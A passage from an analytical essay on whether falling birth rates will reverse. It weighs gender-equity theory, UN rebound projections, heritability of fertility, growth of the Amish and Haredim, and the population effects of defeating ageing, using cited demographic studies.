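Defenders of the theory can reply that the change is unfinished even in Sweden, where women still do more of the unpaid work. That may be true, but the reply makes the theory very hard to test, because any fall in births can count as a sign that men have not yet done enough. Equality did not decline in the Nordic countries while births fell, so something else must have pushed births down. The "shifting priorities" that Kearney and Levine describe are one possible cause.

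The theory is better at explaining differences between countries at a given time. In 2019 the TFR was about 1.7 in Sweden and Denmark, against 1.26 in Italy, 1.23 in Spain and 0.91 in South Korea. Finland, at 1.36, fits less well. Making work and family easier to combine may raise the TFR by a few tenths of a child per woman, which would slow a population's decline considerably, but it has not kept any Nordic country at replacement level.

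By removing the need for paid work, abundance might end the conflict between work and raising children even if men did no more at home, a possibility McDonald and Esping-Andersen did not consider. How far births rose would then depend on how many children people want, and on whether they still want them when they have more free time for other things.

### The rebound in the UN's projections

The United Nations' standard forecast includes a modest recovery in fertility. Its 2024 projections, quoted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, cover countries whose populations have already peaked. In the medium scenario, fertility in these countries rises gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, with a 95 per cent range of 1.2 to 1.8. The UN's statisticians drew on 39 countries where the total fertility rate fell below 2 and then rose for at least two consecutive five-year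 periods. They also justify the rise by expected progress on gender equality and better opportunities for young families.

Menozzi, Spoorenberg and Bassarsky (2024), of the UN Population Division, explain the forecast by arguing that unequal housework and weak support for families in these countries may stop couples from having children they want. This reasoning relies partly on gender-equity theory, so the theory's problems with the Nordic countries also apply to the forecast.

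The choice of 39 countries is also a problem. All of them were included because they had a rebound, so they show how large rebounds have been but are a poor guide to how likely the next country is to have one. Some of those rises also came from the end of the tempo effect, which can happen only once for each wave of postponement.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense", and uses South Korea as an example. Bloom and colleagues, using the UN's 2022 edition, give a Korean TFR of 0.88 for 2021, but South Korea's own statistics office recorded 0.81, so the UN's figure was too high even for a year that had already ended. The office recorded 0.72 for 2023, and the rate has since risen. To reach 1.4, the average the UN expects for the whole group, South Korea would have had to nearly double its 2023 rate. Weil cites an older example, a failed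 1992 forecast for Japan.

Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The UN projects a peak more than a billion higher and about three decades later. The rebound explains only part of that gap, because the two projections also use different estimates of current births. The UN's next edition is late, and *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), from the Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations, reports that aid cuts helped delay it to 2027.

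Even if the UN is right, 1.4 children per woman is still far below replacement, so this would not be the recovery in births that optimists have in mind.

### Richer parents within rich countries

For most of the twentieth century, richer and better-educated people had fewer children than their poorer neighbours. Economists explain this partly by opportunity cost, because high earners give up more income when they take time to raise children. They also point to the quantity–quality trade-off, in which parents spend more on each child and have fewer.

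Bloom and colleagues report that both mechanisms have weakened in rich countries, and that in some places the link between women's employment and small families has reversed. Public education now covers some of the cost of raising a child. Fathers do more at home, and working mothers meet less disapproval. High earners can also pay for childcare, which makes it easier to combine a good job with a large family.

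If the rich have more children because they can buy childcare, then very cheap childcare, perhaps from robots, might let everyone do the same. Higher incomes do seem to raise births when they do not increase the pay parents lose by taking time to care for children. Bloom and colleagues point to studies in which men's higher earnings raised births in places where women did most of the childcare. Income from abundance would be similar, since it would not depend on hours worked.

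But according to Bloom and colleagues, the gap in birth rates between rich and poor has closed because the decline has slowed among educated high earners while continuing among people with lower incomes. This is less hopeful than it might appear, since the rich can come to have more children than the poor without either group having more than before.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see the same pattern worldwide. A Chinese news report on their work, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), describes rapid declines in fertility among poorer and less educated people, who used to keep the average up. Fertility is trending downward in 219 countries and territories, and they found no clear sign of lasting stability in any of them. They suggest that the very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, but that it will still be below replacement.

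It is also hard to forecast what everyone would do from a comparison of rich and poor. People with high incomes differ from others in many ways, such as having more secure jobs and homes. Some of their advantage may also come from being richer than their neighbours, which abundance could not give to everybody. Causal studies, which follow what people do after their income changes, are a better guide.

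### Cheaper land and housing

The price of land is an obvious answer to Weil's point that something must connect low births and low deaths. A smaller population leaves more land and more homes for each person. If that makes it cheaper to start a family, births should rise as the population falls, until they match deaths.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examined this mechanism in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* to find out whether the human population would recover after a catastrophe that killed many people but not everyone. They found that the answer depends on which model of fertility is right.

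If half the population disappears, the survivors have more land. In the Malthusian model, they then have more children, and the population returns to its old size. In a model where social norms set family size, cheaper land doesn't change how many children people have, so the population stays at half its old size until the norms change.

The Barro–Becker model, which economists use most often for modern fertility, gives a mixed result. It assumes that parents value both their own consumption and their children, and that people can build more of every kind of capital, so land never runs short. Having fewer workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes time spent on them more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than about 13 per cent. After a larger loss, it ends up smaller than the loss alone would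 have left it. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

These models describe a sudden loss of people, which leaves their houses and machines behind. When a population shrinks over generations, the houses wear out and nobody replaces them, so only land becomes more plentiful per person. Alexandrie and Eden show that in the Barro–Becker model, a loss that reduces people and capital in the same proportion leaves wages, and therefore births, unchanged.

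Alexandrie and Eden note that economists broadly regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern fertility, for much the same reasons as Weil. A crude comparison of countries supports this view. Finland and Canada have a great deal of land per person, but their TFRs in 2019 were 1.36 and 1.45, lower than the 1.58 and 1.59 of the crowded Netherlands and Belgium. Average density may matter less than the price of a family home in the cities where young people want to live, which can stay high even as a country's population shrinks and its villages empty.

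House prices affect births among owners and renters in opposite ways. Bloom and colleagues cite studies in which rising prices led owners to have more children, because they felt wealthier, and renters to have or plan fewer. Falling prices would presumably help young renters have children and discourage owners whose savings were in their homes, so the total effect would depend on who owned the housing.

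One place to look for the effect is in countries that are already shrinking. Menozzi and colleagues count 63 countries and areas whose populations had peaked by 2024. These hold 28 per cent of the world's people, and nearly all have fertility below replacement. Most have shrunk only a little, so their low fertility is weak evidence against a feedback that might need a much larger fall in population. Menozzi and colleagues expect the group's population to drop by 14 per cent over the next 30 years, which will be a somewhat better test.

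Cheaper land could prevent extinction and still allow a very large decline, because the strength of the feedback would decide where the population settled. If, for illustration, each halving of the population added 0.2 to the TFR, a country starting at 1.5 would need three halvings to get back to 2.1, and would stabilise at one-eighth of its original size. If each halving added 0.6, it would stabilise at half.

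Alexandrie and Eden accept that Malthusian conditions could return, for example if AI labour and the capital it builds grew until energy or land became the binding limit. Land would then be one of the few things that abundance could not make cheap. A smaller population would leave more land for each person, but people would still have to compete with machines for it.

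## The case that high-fertility groups restart growth

A population that averages 1.5 children per woman includes some women with none and some with six. If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, they will make up a growing share of each generation, and the average will eventually rise. This selection argument does not require anyone to change their mind about how many children to have, and it does not depend on policy, cheap land or a fairer division of housework.

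### Why large families gain ground

Suppose half the women in a country have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three-quarters of the children then grow up in families with three children, and the average child grows up in a family with 2.5. If all daughters copied their mothers, the next generation would average 2.5 children per woman. If mothers had no influence on their daughters' family size, the average would stay at two.

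Parents may exert that influence through upbringing, genes, or both. People may inherit traits that affect how many children they have, such as a fondness for children, a careful temperament or good reproductive health. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that comes from genetic differences. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews studies of twins, adopted children and family trees, most of which put the heritability of family size in modern rich countries between 0.2 and 0.4. Genes generally explained more of the variation than shared upbringing did.

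In the oldest of these studies, from 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. In a later Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 per cent with four or more siblings had 15.1 per cent of the group's babies by the end of 1994. Everyone in the group was still only about 26, so part of the difference may be that people from large families start having children earlier.

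The heritability of fertility can change quickly when circumstances change. Among Danish twins it was close to zero before the country's birth rates fell, and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. Collins and Page suggest that changes such as better contraception increased the effect of inherited differences on how many children people had. Another change, such as abundance, could raise or lower heritability again.

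### A forecast that includes heritability

The UN's method assumes that fertility in a low-fertility country fluctuates around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, which livestock breeders use to predict how much a herd will change from one generation to the next:

change in average fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

*f* is the average number of children per woman, *θ* is the size of the family that the average child comes from, and *h*² is heritability. In the country where half the women have one child and half have three, a heritability of 0.3 raises *f* by 0.3 × (2.5 − 2), or 0.15 children.

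Collins and Page set heritability at 0.3 and assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the spread of random counts. In a Poisson distribution, *θ* is always one more than *f*, so their model adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation to every low-fertility country, whatever its starting fertility.

One forecast, based on UN data from 2017, puts the world's total fertility rate (TFR) at 2.21 at the end of this century if fertility is heritable, against 1.82 if it is not. With heritability, world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5 per cent chance that growth stops before then. Europe's TFR rises to 2.46, and its population stays near 800 million instead of falling to 660 million.

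So far, no later cohort has returned to replacement fertility in the low-fertility countries that Geruso and Spears studied. If selection was adding 0.3 children per woman in each generation, something else was lowering fertility by at least as much.

Collins and Page assume in their forecast that no new low-fertility lifestyle will appear, but they say robotics, AI and very attractive virtual reality could upset the forecast. They also describe a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in which a new lifestyle with few children spreads quickly through a population that used to have many. People who prefer large families despite the new lifestyle then increase their share, and fertility recovers. But fertility can stay low indefinitely if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing.

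On this account, fertility depends on whether culture changes faster than selection can act across generations of about 30 years. AI might greatly speed up cultural change but would not shorten generations. One of the two researchers, however, replied to a critic that selection's effects accumulate, so any cultural explanation of lasting decline must show what keeps offsetting them.

### Groups that keep their distance

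The economist Robin Hanson doubts that selection will raise fertility across whole populations. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he is suspicious of the idea that selection will now become strong enough to do so, because it did not visibly reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the fertility decline of the last few centuries.

Hanson expects growth to return through a few small religious groups. His main examples are the Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts technology, and ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares them to the early Christians, who he says outbred the rest of the Roman Empire.

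Hanson thinks insularity distinguishes these groups. Many countries once had cultures that were quite resistant to outside influence, yet their birth rates still fell to similarly low levels. He thinks only a group that limits contact much more strictly can keep its own family norms, and that only a handful have done so in the last few centuries.

Hanson expects the world economy to shrink and innovation to stall once population falls, "unless we achieve full AGI or end aging by then". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all human work. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* (Overcoming Bias), he expects the economic decline to start in about 40 years and calls human-level AI or strong longevity before then "off chances".

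AI has since advanced too fast for the first possibility to be considered remote. If it arrives, the economy can grow without more people, and Hanson's reason for thinking that groups like the Amish lose little by rejecting new technology no longer holds. They would become much poorer than their neighbours, which might persuade more of their children to leave. But this would not by itself stop the group from growing, since the Amish do not need to outcompete anyone economically to raise large families.

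The prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a population of 10 billion shrinks by 1 per cent a year, roughly the long-run effect of 1.5 children per woman, while a separate group of 10 million grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Shrinking majority | Growing group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 100 | 3.7 billion | 74 million | 3.8 billion |
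| 207 | 1.26 billion | 630 million | 1.9 billion |
| 230 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| 300 | 500 million | 4 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 345 | 320 million | 9.9 billion | 10.2 billion |

The total population reaches its low near 1.9 billion after about 207 years, and the two populations are equal at about a billion each after 230. The high-fertility group barely affects the total for the first century, so it would hardly change forecasts to 2100.

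The group's starting size matters less than its growth rate. Starting with 1 million people would delay the point at which the two populations become equal by about 77 years. If the group grew at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the populations would take 345 years to become equal, and by then each would have only about 320 million people. The prediction depends mainly on whether a group can keep growing for two or three centuries.

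### When passing on family size is not enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that selection does not guarantee growth. They accept that some groups have more children than others and that parents pass this tendency on, but say the population can still shrink to nothing.

Their model has a high-fertility group and a low-fertility group. Women in the high-fertility group have more than one daughter each on average, and women in the low-fertility group have fewer than one. Some children of the high-fertility group leave it and adopt small families. In the simplest version nobody moves the other way, and the high-fertility group grows only if

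daughters per woman × retention rate > 1

where the retention rate is the share of children who stay and follow the group's family norms. A group with 3 daughters per woman and 85 per cent retention passes easily, since 3 × 0.85 is 2.55. A group with 1.25 daughters and 70 per cent retention fails, since 1.25 × 0.7 is 0.875. Its women have about 2.6 children each, well above replacement, yet the group loses an eighth of its members every generation. The low-fertility group is shrinking too, so eventually the whole population disappears.

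By the same rule, a group with 95 per cent retention needs about 2.2 children per woman to maintain its numbers. It needs about 2.5 at 85 per cent retention, 3.0 at 70 per cent and 4.2 at 50 per cent.

People may also join the high-fertility group. Arenberg and colleagues prove in an appendix that when children switch in both directions, the population shrinks if

*p*ₕ*F*ₕ < [1 − *F*ₕ*F*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*F*ₕ − 1)*p*ₗ] / (1 − *F*ₗ)

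where *F*ₕ and *F*ₗ are daughters per woman in the high- and low-fertility groups, and *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the shares of children who stay in each. Their example has 1.2 daughters per woman in one group and 0.33 in the other. Four-fifths of the high-fertility group's children stay, and a quarter of the other group's children join them. Daughters would resemble their mothers closely in that world, and population would still decline.

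The population in this example would decline by about 1.3 per cent a generation, and raising the high-fertility group's retention from 80 to 82 per cent would be enough to make it grow. The example shows that growth is not automatic and, as the researchers conclude, depends on the actual numbers.

They use the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover mostly poorer countries, to compare how many children women born from the early 1950s to the late 1980s had by age 30. That number fell in 46 of 48 countries, which have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. In India they split women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town or a village, and the number fell in all 16.

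Religious Americans show the same pattern. Between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, completed family size fell by about 20 per cent among both religious and non-religious women. The share of Americans who called themselves religious dropped from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, so retention was also poor.

These are good reasons to doubt that large, loosely bounded groups will restart growth. They count less against Hanson's claim, because southern Indian villagers and American churchgoers do not cut themselves off from the surrounding culture. Refuting his claim would require fertility to fall among the Amish and the Haredim too.

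Forecasts also depend on how researchers divide the population into groups. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), a blog, criticises projections for a single country that show decline when forecasters divide people by race and growth when they divide them by religion. It argues that dividing the same people differently should not create growth. A different division can do so, though, if the differences between the groups last. For example, a population may be constant overall because half of it is growing by 1 per cent a year and the other half is shrinking by 1 per cent. A forecast that treats it as one group shows no change, while a forecast that treats it as two shows it 54 per cent larger after a century. Forecasts by group therefore depend on the assumption that people born into a group will stay in it and keep its birth rate.

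### The Amish and the Haredim today

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish in June 2026, and reports five or more children per family and a retention rate of at least 85 per cent. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff found a total fertility rate of just over six in both census survey data and the community's own registries.

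At six children per woman, each woman has about 2.9 daughters who survive to adulthood. If 85 per cent of them stay in the community, each generation is about 2.4 times as large as the last, and the population grows by around 3 per cent a year. The Amish population has grown by 3.1 per cent a year since 2017, and at that pace it would reach a billion in about 250 years. The most recent annual increase was only 2.5 per cent, though a single year's change in an estimate of this kind means little.

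Young Amish are probably less likely to leave than they used to be. The anthropologists Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran estimated that the share who leave fell from 18–24 per cent to 10–15 per cent. They suggest that selection is at work here too, because those least suited to Amish life leave and do not pass on their traits to the next generation of Amish. The outside world may also have become less appealing to young Amish.

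Amish fertility has fallen, but slowly. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, found that the total fertility rate in one settlement fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014. Married women there still had an average of 6.9 births over their lives.

Haredi fertility has changed faster. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, used Israeli government records to show that it rose from 4.8 births per woman in 1955 to a peak of 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 in 2020 and was the same in 2023. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put it at 6.5 for 2021–23, down from 7.5 two decades earlier.

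According to Regev and Miletzky, about 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community and 1.5 per cent of other young Israelis join it. The Haredi population of about 1.3 million is growing by 3.45 per cent a year after allowing for these moves. Haredim will make up 23 per cent of Israel's population in 2065 if their fertility holds at 6.2 children per woman, or 18 per cent if it averages 5.0. An earlier official forecast was 32 per cent.

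*Israel 2025* (2025), from the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, forecasts a steeper fall, to a completed fertility of 4.3 by the end of the 2030s. The forecast relies on births to women now in their twenties. But young Haredim are marrying later, so it may count some postponed births as lost. The married share of those aged 18 to 24 fell from 46 per cent in 2014 to about 35 per cent in 2024.

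Even if Haredi women had 4.3 children each and retention stayed at its present level, each generation would be nearly 1.8 times as large as the last, which is about 2 per cent growth a year, the rate in the table. At that fertility, half of the children would have to leave the community to stop growth, and at 6.2 children per woman, about two-thirds would.

The strongest reason for caution is that a forecaster in 1975 who used birth rates to predict Israel's fastest-growing group would have picked the wrong one. Regev and Miletzky's data show that Arab citizens had more children than Haredim for most of the 1970s, with a peak of 6.2 births per woman, but by 2022 the Arab rate had fallen to 2.6. The Haredi birth rate might fall too, and two or three centuries is plenty of time for that to happen.

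### What abundance and longer lives would change

Abundance would remove several of the pressures that seem to have lowered Haredi fertility. Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing prices, the cost of living, more demanding jobs for women and cuts in child allowances all played a part, though they do not test these causes separately. If AI made homes and food very cheap, Haredi families might return to having seven children. An equal income for every person, children included, would work like a very large child allowance.

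Separate communities would also become cheaper to found because robots could clear land and put up buildings, though they could not make more land. The Amish started 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland among the reasons. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that 300 million Amish could not live in small rural settlements, and that moving to cities would expose them to mainstream culture and lower their fertility. The Haredim are a partial counterexample. They average 6.3 births per woman in Jerusalem and Bnei Brak, two crowded cities. In Tel Aviv, where they are more integrated, they average 3.4, although that may be because less strict families choose to live there.

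More contact with outside culture would slow these groups' growth. The share of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in 2024, according to Cahaner and Malach. Fertility fell by about one child per woman over roughly the same period, so any effect of the internet has been gradual. AI entertainment and companions may attract people more strongly than the internet has. But AI could also help a group limit outside contact, for example with tutors that teach only what the elders approve.

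The difficulty of leaving might change the most. A young man who leaves the Haredi world today often has little secular schooling. Only 16 per cent of Haredi boys take any of the exams that lead to university, against 86 per cent in the state schools. If nobody needed a job, that disadvantage would matter far less, and more of those who were already unhappy might leave. They would still lose family and friends, which may be the greater deterrent. Nobody has measured how retention responds when leaving becomes easier, and that response matters more to the selection argument than the heritability of fertility.

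Longer lives would delay any takeover by a high-fertility group. The majority in the table shrinks because its old people die. If medicine ended deaths from old age and the majority stayed at 10 billion, a group growing by 2 per cent a year would need about 345 years to match it instead of 230, and the total population would not fall. Later births would also slow the group's growth. A group that doubles every generation grows by 2.8 per cent a year if mothers give birth at 25 on average, but by 1.4 per cent if they give birth at 50.

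### Could a society prevent it?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers came to outnumber them and gradually took the land. A world population descended mainly from the groups that had the most children could be another example, especially if renewed growth ended in poverty.

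Assadi identifies conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage, or states could coordinate strongly enough to ban them by agreement. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all of them failing to appear. Someone who gave each condition an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more.

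If defence became easier, low-fertility countries would be safer from invasion, but high-fertility countries would also be safer from outside pressure to lower their birth rates, so world population would still grow. Preventing this would require nearly all states to coordinate, because one country that let high-fertility groups grow would be enough to raise world population.

Governments already influence these groups through allowances, schooling and housing, without any world authority. But that influence may shrink as the groups grow. The two main Haredi parties won 8.2 per cent of the Israeli vote in 1992 and 14.1 per cent in 2022. Hanson, who prefers a world inherited by such groups to human extinction, fears instead that the majority will force its culture on them while they are still small, and that their fertility will then fall to everyone else's level.

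Assadi thinks advanced technology could make lasting control easier. AI systems with stable goals could enforce rules indefinitely, and people who did not age would not hand power to successors with different values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the same problem in *Deep Utopia*, where population growth threatens to drag incomes back down. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, he hints at cooperation as the answer but doesn't develop the idea. Cooperation would most need to include groups like the Haredim, but theirs would be the hardest to get because they regard having children as a religious commandment.

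## The case that longer lives will crowd the planet

Low birth rates shrink a population only because people die. The world has about 134 million births and roughly 60 million deaths a year, so its population grows by a little over 70 million. Most of those who die are old. If medicine ended deaths from old age and births stayed where they are, the population would grow by more than 100 million a year, and the peak that the UN expects in the 2080s would not come.

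The philosopher More, who supports life extension, writes in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* that its supporters have heard the overcrowding objection for more than half a century. The objection does not depend on birth rates recovering. A population stays the same size only if deaths match births, and a cure for ageing would remove most deaths. Even if people had very few children, the population would then keep growing until births had fallen nearly to zero.

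The critics are right that longer lives would make the population larger at every future date than it would otherwise be, but births would determine whether it kept growing.

### What extra years do

With 130 million births a year, the world's population would level off at 9.75 billion if people live to 75 on average, and at 19.5 billion if they live to 150, as Amodei envisions.

The doubling would take 75 years. If everyone who would have died at 75 lived to 150, old-age deaths would stop for 75 years while births continued, and the population would grow by 130 million a year. Then the first of these people would reach 150, deaths would rise to match births, and growth would end.

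Dividing the length of life by the length of a generation gives the same result. If mothers give birth at 30 on average, 2.5 generations are alive at once when people live 75 years, and five when they live 150. The long-run growth rate is still zero because, as More puts it, longer life changes the constant in the growth equation but not the exponential rate.

More illustrates the point with two countries, one where people live to 40 on average and have five children per family, and one where they live to 90 and have four. More says that the short-lived country grows faster, but this is true only if nearly all its children grow up. In real populations with a life expectancy of 40, about four in ten girls die before the usual age of childbearing. Five children per woman then yield about 1.5 surviving daughters, while four in the long-lived country yield about 1.9, so the long-lived country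 would grow faster.

More's rule therefore holds only for years added after childbearing. Nearly all the years that a treatment for ageing would add come after childbearing, because in rich countries almost every girl already reaches adulthood.

Parents who expect their children to survive have a reason to have fewer, but keeping an 80-year-old alive doesn't give a young couple that reason. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* argues that longer lives would probably reduce population pressure, because birth rates fell even more than death rates where fewer people died of malaria. But malaria mostly kills children, so this is weaker evidence about what would happen if old people lived longer.

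Longer lives add proportionally more to shrinking populations than to growing ones. If everyone lives to 150, the people over 75 were born, on average, about 75 years before the people under 75. With 1.5 children per woman, births fall by about 1.1 per cent a year, so there are 2.3 times as many people over 75 as under 75. Doubling the lifespan from 75 to 150 therefore makes the population 3.3 times as large as it would have been. In a population growing by 2 per cent a year, like the high-fertility groups that Hanson describes, the people over 75 come from much smaller generations, and doubling the lifespan adds only 22 per cent.

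After this gain, the population keeps shrinking by 1.1 per cent a year. It reaches any given size about 108 years later than it would have with shorter lives.

Even the increase in population would disappear if people delayed having children in proportion to their longer lives. Goldstein and Schlag (1999), in *Longer Life and Population Growth*, show this with a simple model. Suppose people live to 150 and have their children at 60 instead of 30. Each generation still has 3.9 billion births, but they are spread over 60 years instead of 30, or 65 million a year. Multiplying by 150 gives 9.75 billion people, the same as before. If mothers' average age at childbirth rose only to 45, the population would be 13 billion.

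### If nobody died

In the extreme case nobody dies at all, while women have the same number of children as before and at the same ages. World population is then today's 8.2 billion plus every future birth. If yearly births start at 130 million and fall by a constant share *δ* each year, the future births add up to

130 million / *δ*

At a total fertility rate of about 1.4, births fall by about 1.3 per cent a year. With 130 million births a year at the start, future births would total 130 million / 0.013, or 10 billion. If no one died, the population would therefore level off near 18 billion. At replacement-level fertility, births would stay constant and the population would rise by 130 million a year without limit.

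| TFR | Yearly change in births | Population after 100 years | After 300 years | Eventual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.5% | 13 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| 1.4 | −1.3% | 15 billion | 18 billion | 18 billion |
| 1.8 | −0.5% | 18 billion | 28 billion | 34 billion |
| 2.1 | 0 | 21 billion | 47 billion | no limit |
| 2.5 | +0.6% | 26 billion | over 110 billion | no limit |

These figures are based on the same fertility for the whole world from the start, but the world TFR is 2.3. If births stayed at 130 million a year for 50 years and only then began to fall by 1.3 per cent a year, the limit would be about 25 billion instead of 18 billion.

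Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who study ageing with population data, reach the same conclusion with the sum 1/(1 − *r*), which earlier gave the number of future births. If nobody dies, it also gives the final population as a multiple of the starting one. With one child per couple, each generation is half the size of the last, so *r* is one half and the population only doubles. For example, a thousand couples have a thousand children, who form 500 couples. These have 500 children, who form 250 couples. However long this continues, there are never more than 2,000 couples. *Calculating population growth in immortal society*, a thread on a mathematics forum, quotes the Gavrilovs' passage because a reader found it baffling.

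The formula gives too high a figure for today's world because it treats everyone alive as a single generation that has yet to have children. At a TFR of 1.4, it gives about 25 billion people. The earlier calculation gives 18 billion because about half of the people now alive are over 30, and many of them will have no more children.

Jay Olshansky made a similar calculation for the United States in a 2002 presentation that More quotes. With no deaths, the population would grow at its birth rate of about 15 per thousand a year, which Olshansky pointed out was slower than its growth during the post-war baby boom. He put the doubling time at 53 years, although steady growth of 1.5 per cent doubles a population in about 46. The comparison with the baby boom is less reassuring than it sounds, because the boom lasted less than 20 years. But growth would fall below 1.5 per cent as more of the population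 passed childbearing age, because there would be fewer births per thousand people even if women had just as many children.

A population without deaths has an upper limit only if fertility stays below replacement everywhere, permanently. Any group that stayed above replacement would grow without limit, and no deaths elsewhere would offset its growth. People who say longer lives will not crowd the planet are therefore relying on the same forecast of lasting low fertility that Geruso and Spears see as a danger.

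### Sweden without ageing

Gavrilov and Gavrilova applied this reasoning to Sweden in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010). They chose Sweden for its detailed and accurate records, as they explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*. They started from the 2005 population of 9.1 million and held that year's birth rates, about 1.8 children per woman, constant for a century. The table gives the results as More reports them. The last column compares each scenario with the one in which mortality does not change.

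| Scenario | Change in population, 2005–2105 | Compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −33% | n/a |
| No ageing after 60, for a tenth of people | −28% | +8% |
| The same, with 1 per cent more people joining each year until only 5 per cent refuse | −13.5% | +30% |
| No ageing after 60, for everyone | +22% | +83% |
| Rejuvenation from 60 | +22% | +83% |
| Rejuvenation from 40 | +47% | +120% |

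"No ageing after 60" means that the risk of death stops rising at 60, but people still die. Median lifespan goes from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women, which implies a yearly risk of death after 60 of just under 1 per cent for men and about half a per cent for women. In the rejuvenation scenarios, the risk falls after the starting age to that of a 10-year-old and stays there. Surprisingly, More gives the same 22 per cent for rejuvenation from 60 as for no ageing after 60, though a risk that falls almost to zero should leave many more people alive.

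The age at which treatment starts also makes a large difference. In an earlier version that Gavrilov and Gavrilova presented in 2009, ageing stopped at 50 and Sweden's population grew from 9.1 to 13.3 million in only 50 years. *Demographic consequences of defeating ageing* (2010), which summarises that version, gives the rise as 35 per cent, but its figures imply 46 per cent.

Gavrilov and Gavrilova concluded that population is "surprisingly slow" to respond to even dramatic life extension. That fairly describes the rise in Sweden's population from 9.1 million to about 11 million by 2105, but it understates the effect of ending ageing after 60. Without the treatment, low fertility would have cut the population by a third, to about 6 million, so the treatment adds about five million people, or 83 per cent. A country at replacement-level fertility would have no such decline to offset the gain.

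Their projections also leave out migration. Sweden's actual population had grown to 10.4 million by 2021, mainly through immigration. That was most of the way to the figure projected for 2105, without any treatment for ageing.

In the interview, Gavrilov and Gavrilova did not extend the result to the whole world. They said that would need a separate study, with a set of scenarios instead of a single forecast, because the answer depends on future fertility.

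### The world without ageing

Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) had already built such scenarios in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*. They used International Futures, a University of Denver forecasting system that links population to the economy, energy use and the environment. They imagined a treatment that spread to everyone over 20 years from 2020, nearly eliminated death and illness from disease, and ended infertility.

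*A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*, a page on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for anti-ageing research, quotes the model's results. With the treatment, world population reaches 14.8 billion in 2100 and is still growing. In the base case, where life expectancy rises more slowly, it is 10.1 billion, so the treatment adds 4.7 billion people, or 47 per cent.

Hughes and colleagues allowed for the treatment to change the number of births. Women who stayed fertile for longer might have more children, but governments and the public might want fewer births to limit population growth. Depending on which effect is stronger, the projected population in 2100 ranges from 11.6 billion to 20 billion. That 8.4 billion difference is nearly twice what the treatment adds in the main scenario.

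Hughes and colleagues write that populations would "surge", while Gavrilov and Gavrilova reach a very different conclusion for Sweden, mainly because Sweden's population would shrink by a third without the treatment, while the world's would grow to 10.1 billion. The treatment adds a larger percentage to Sweden's population than to the world's. Sweden has a higher share of old people whose lives it could extend, and the Swedish projection covers a full century of treatment, against 60 to 80 years in the global one.

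Financial interest does not explain the difference either. The Methuselah and SENS foundations, which promote anti-ageing research, supported the Swedish projections, and Hughes and colleagues first wrote their study as a report to the SENS Foundation.

The base case's 10.1 billion for 2100 is still close to the UN's current 10.2 billion, though it would be too high if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about an earlier and lower peak. The treatment's assumed start date of 2020 has passed. A later start would leave it less time to add people by 2100, but would not reduce its eventual effect.

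The assumption that everyone gets the treatment matters more. Hughes and colleagues estimate that at $10,000 for each added year of healthy life, not even the richest countries could afford to provide the treatment widely. At the $5,000 they assume, rich countries could afford it, but poor and middle-income countries would still struggle, even with discounts of up to 95 per cent for the poorest.

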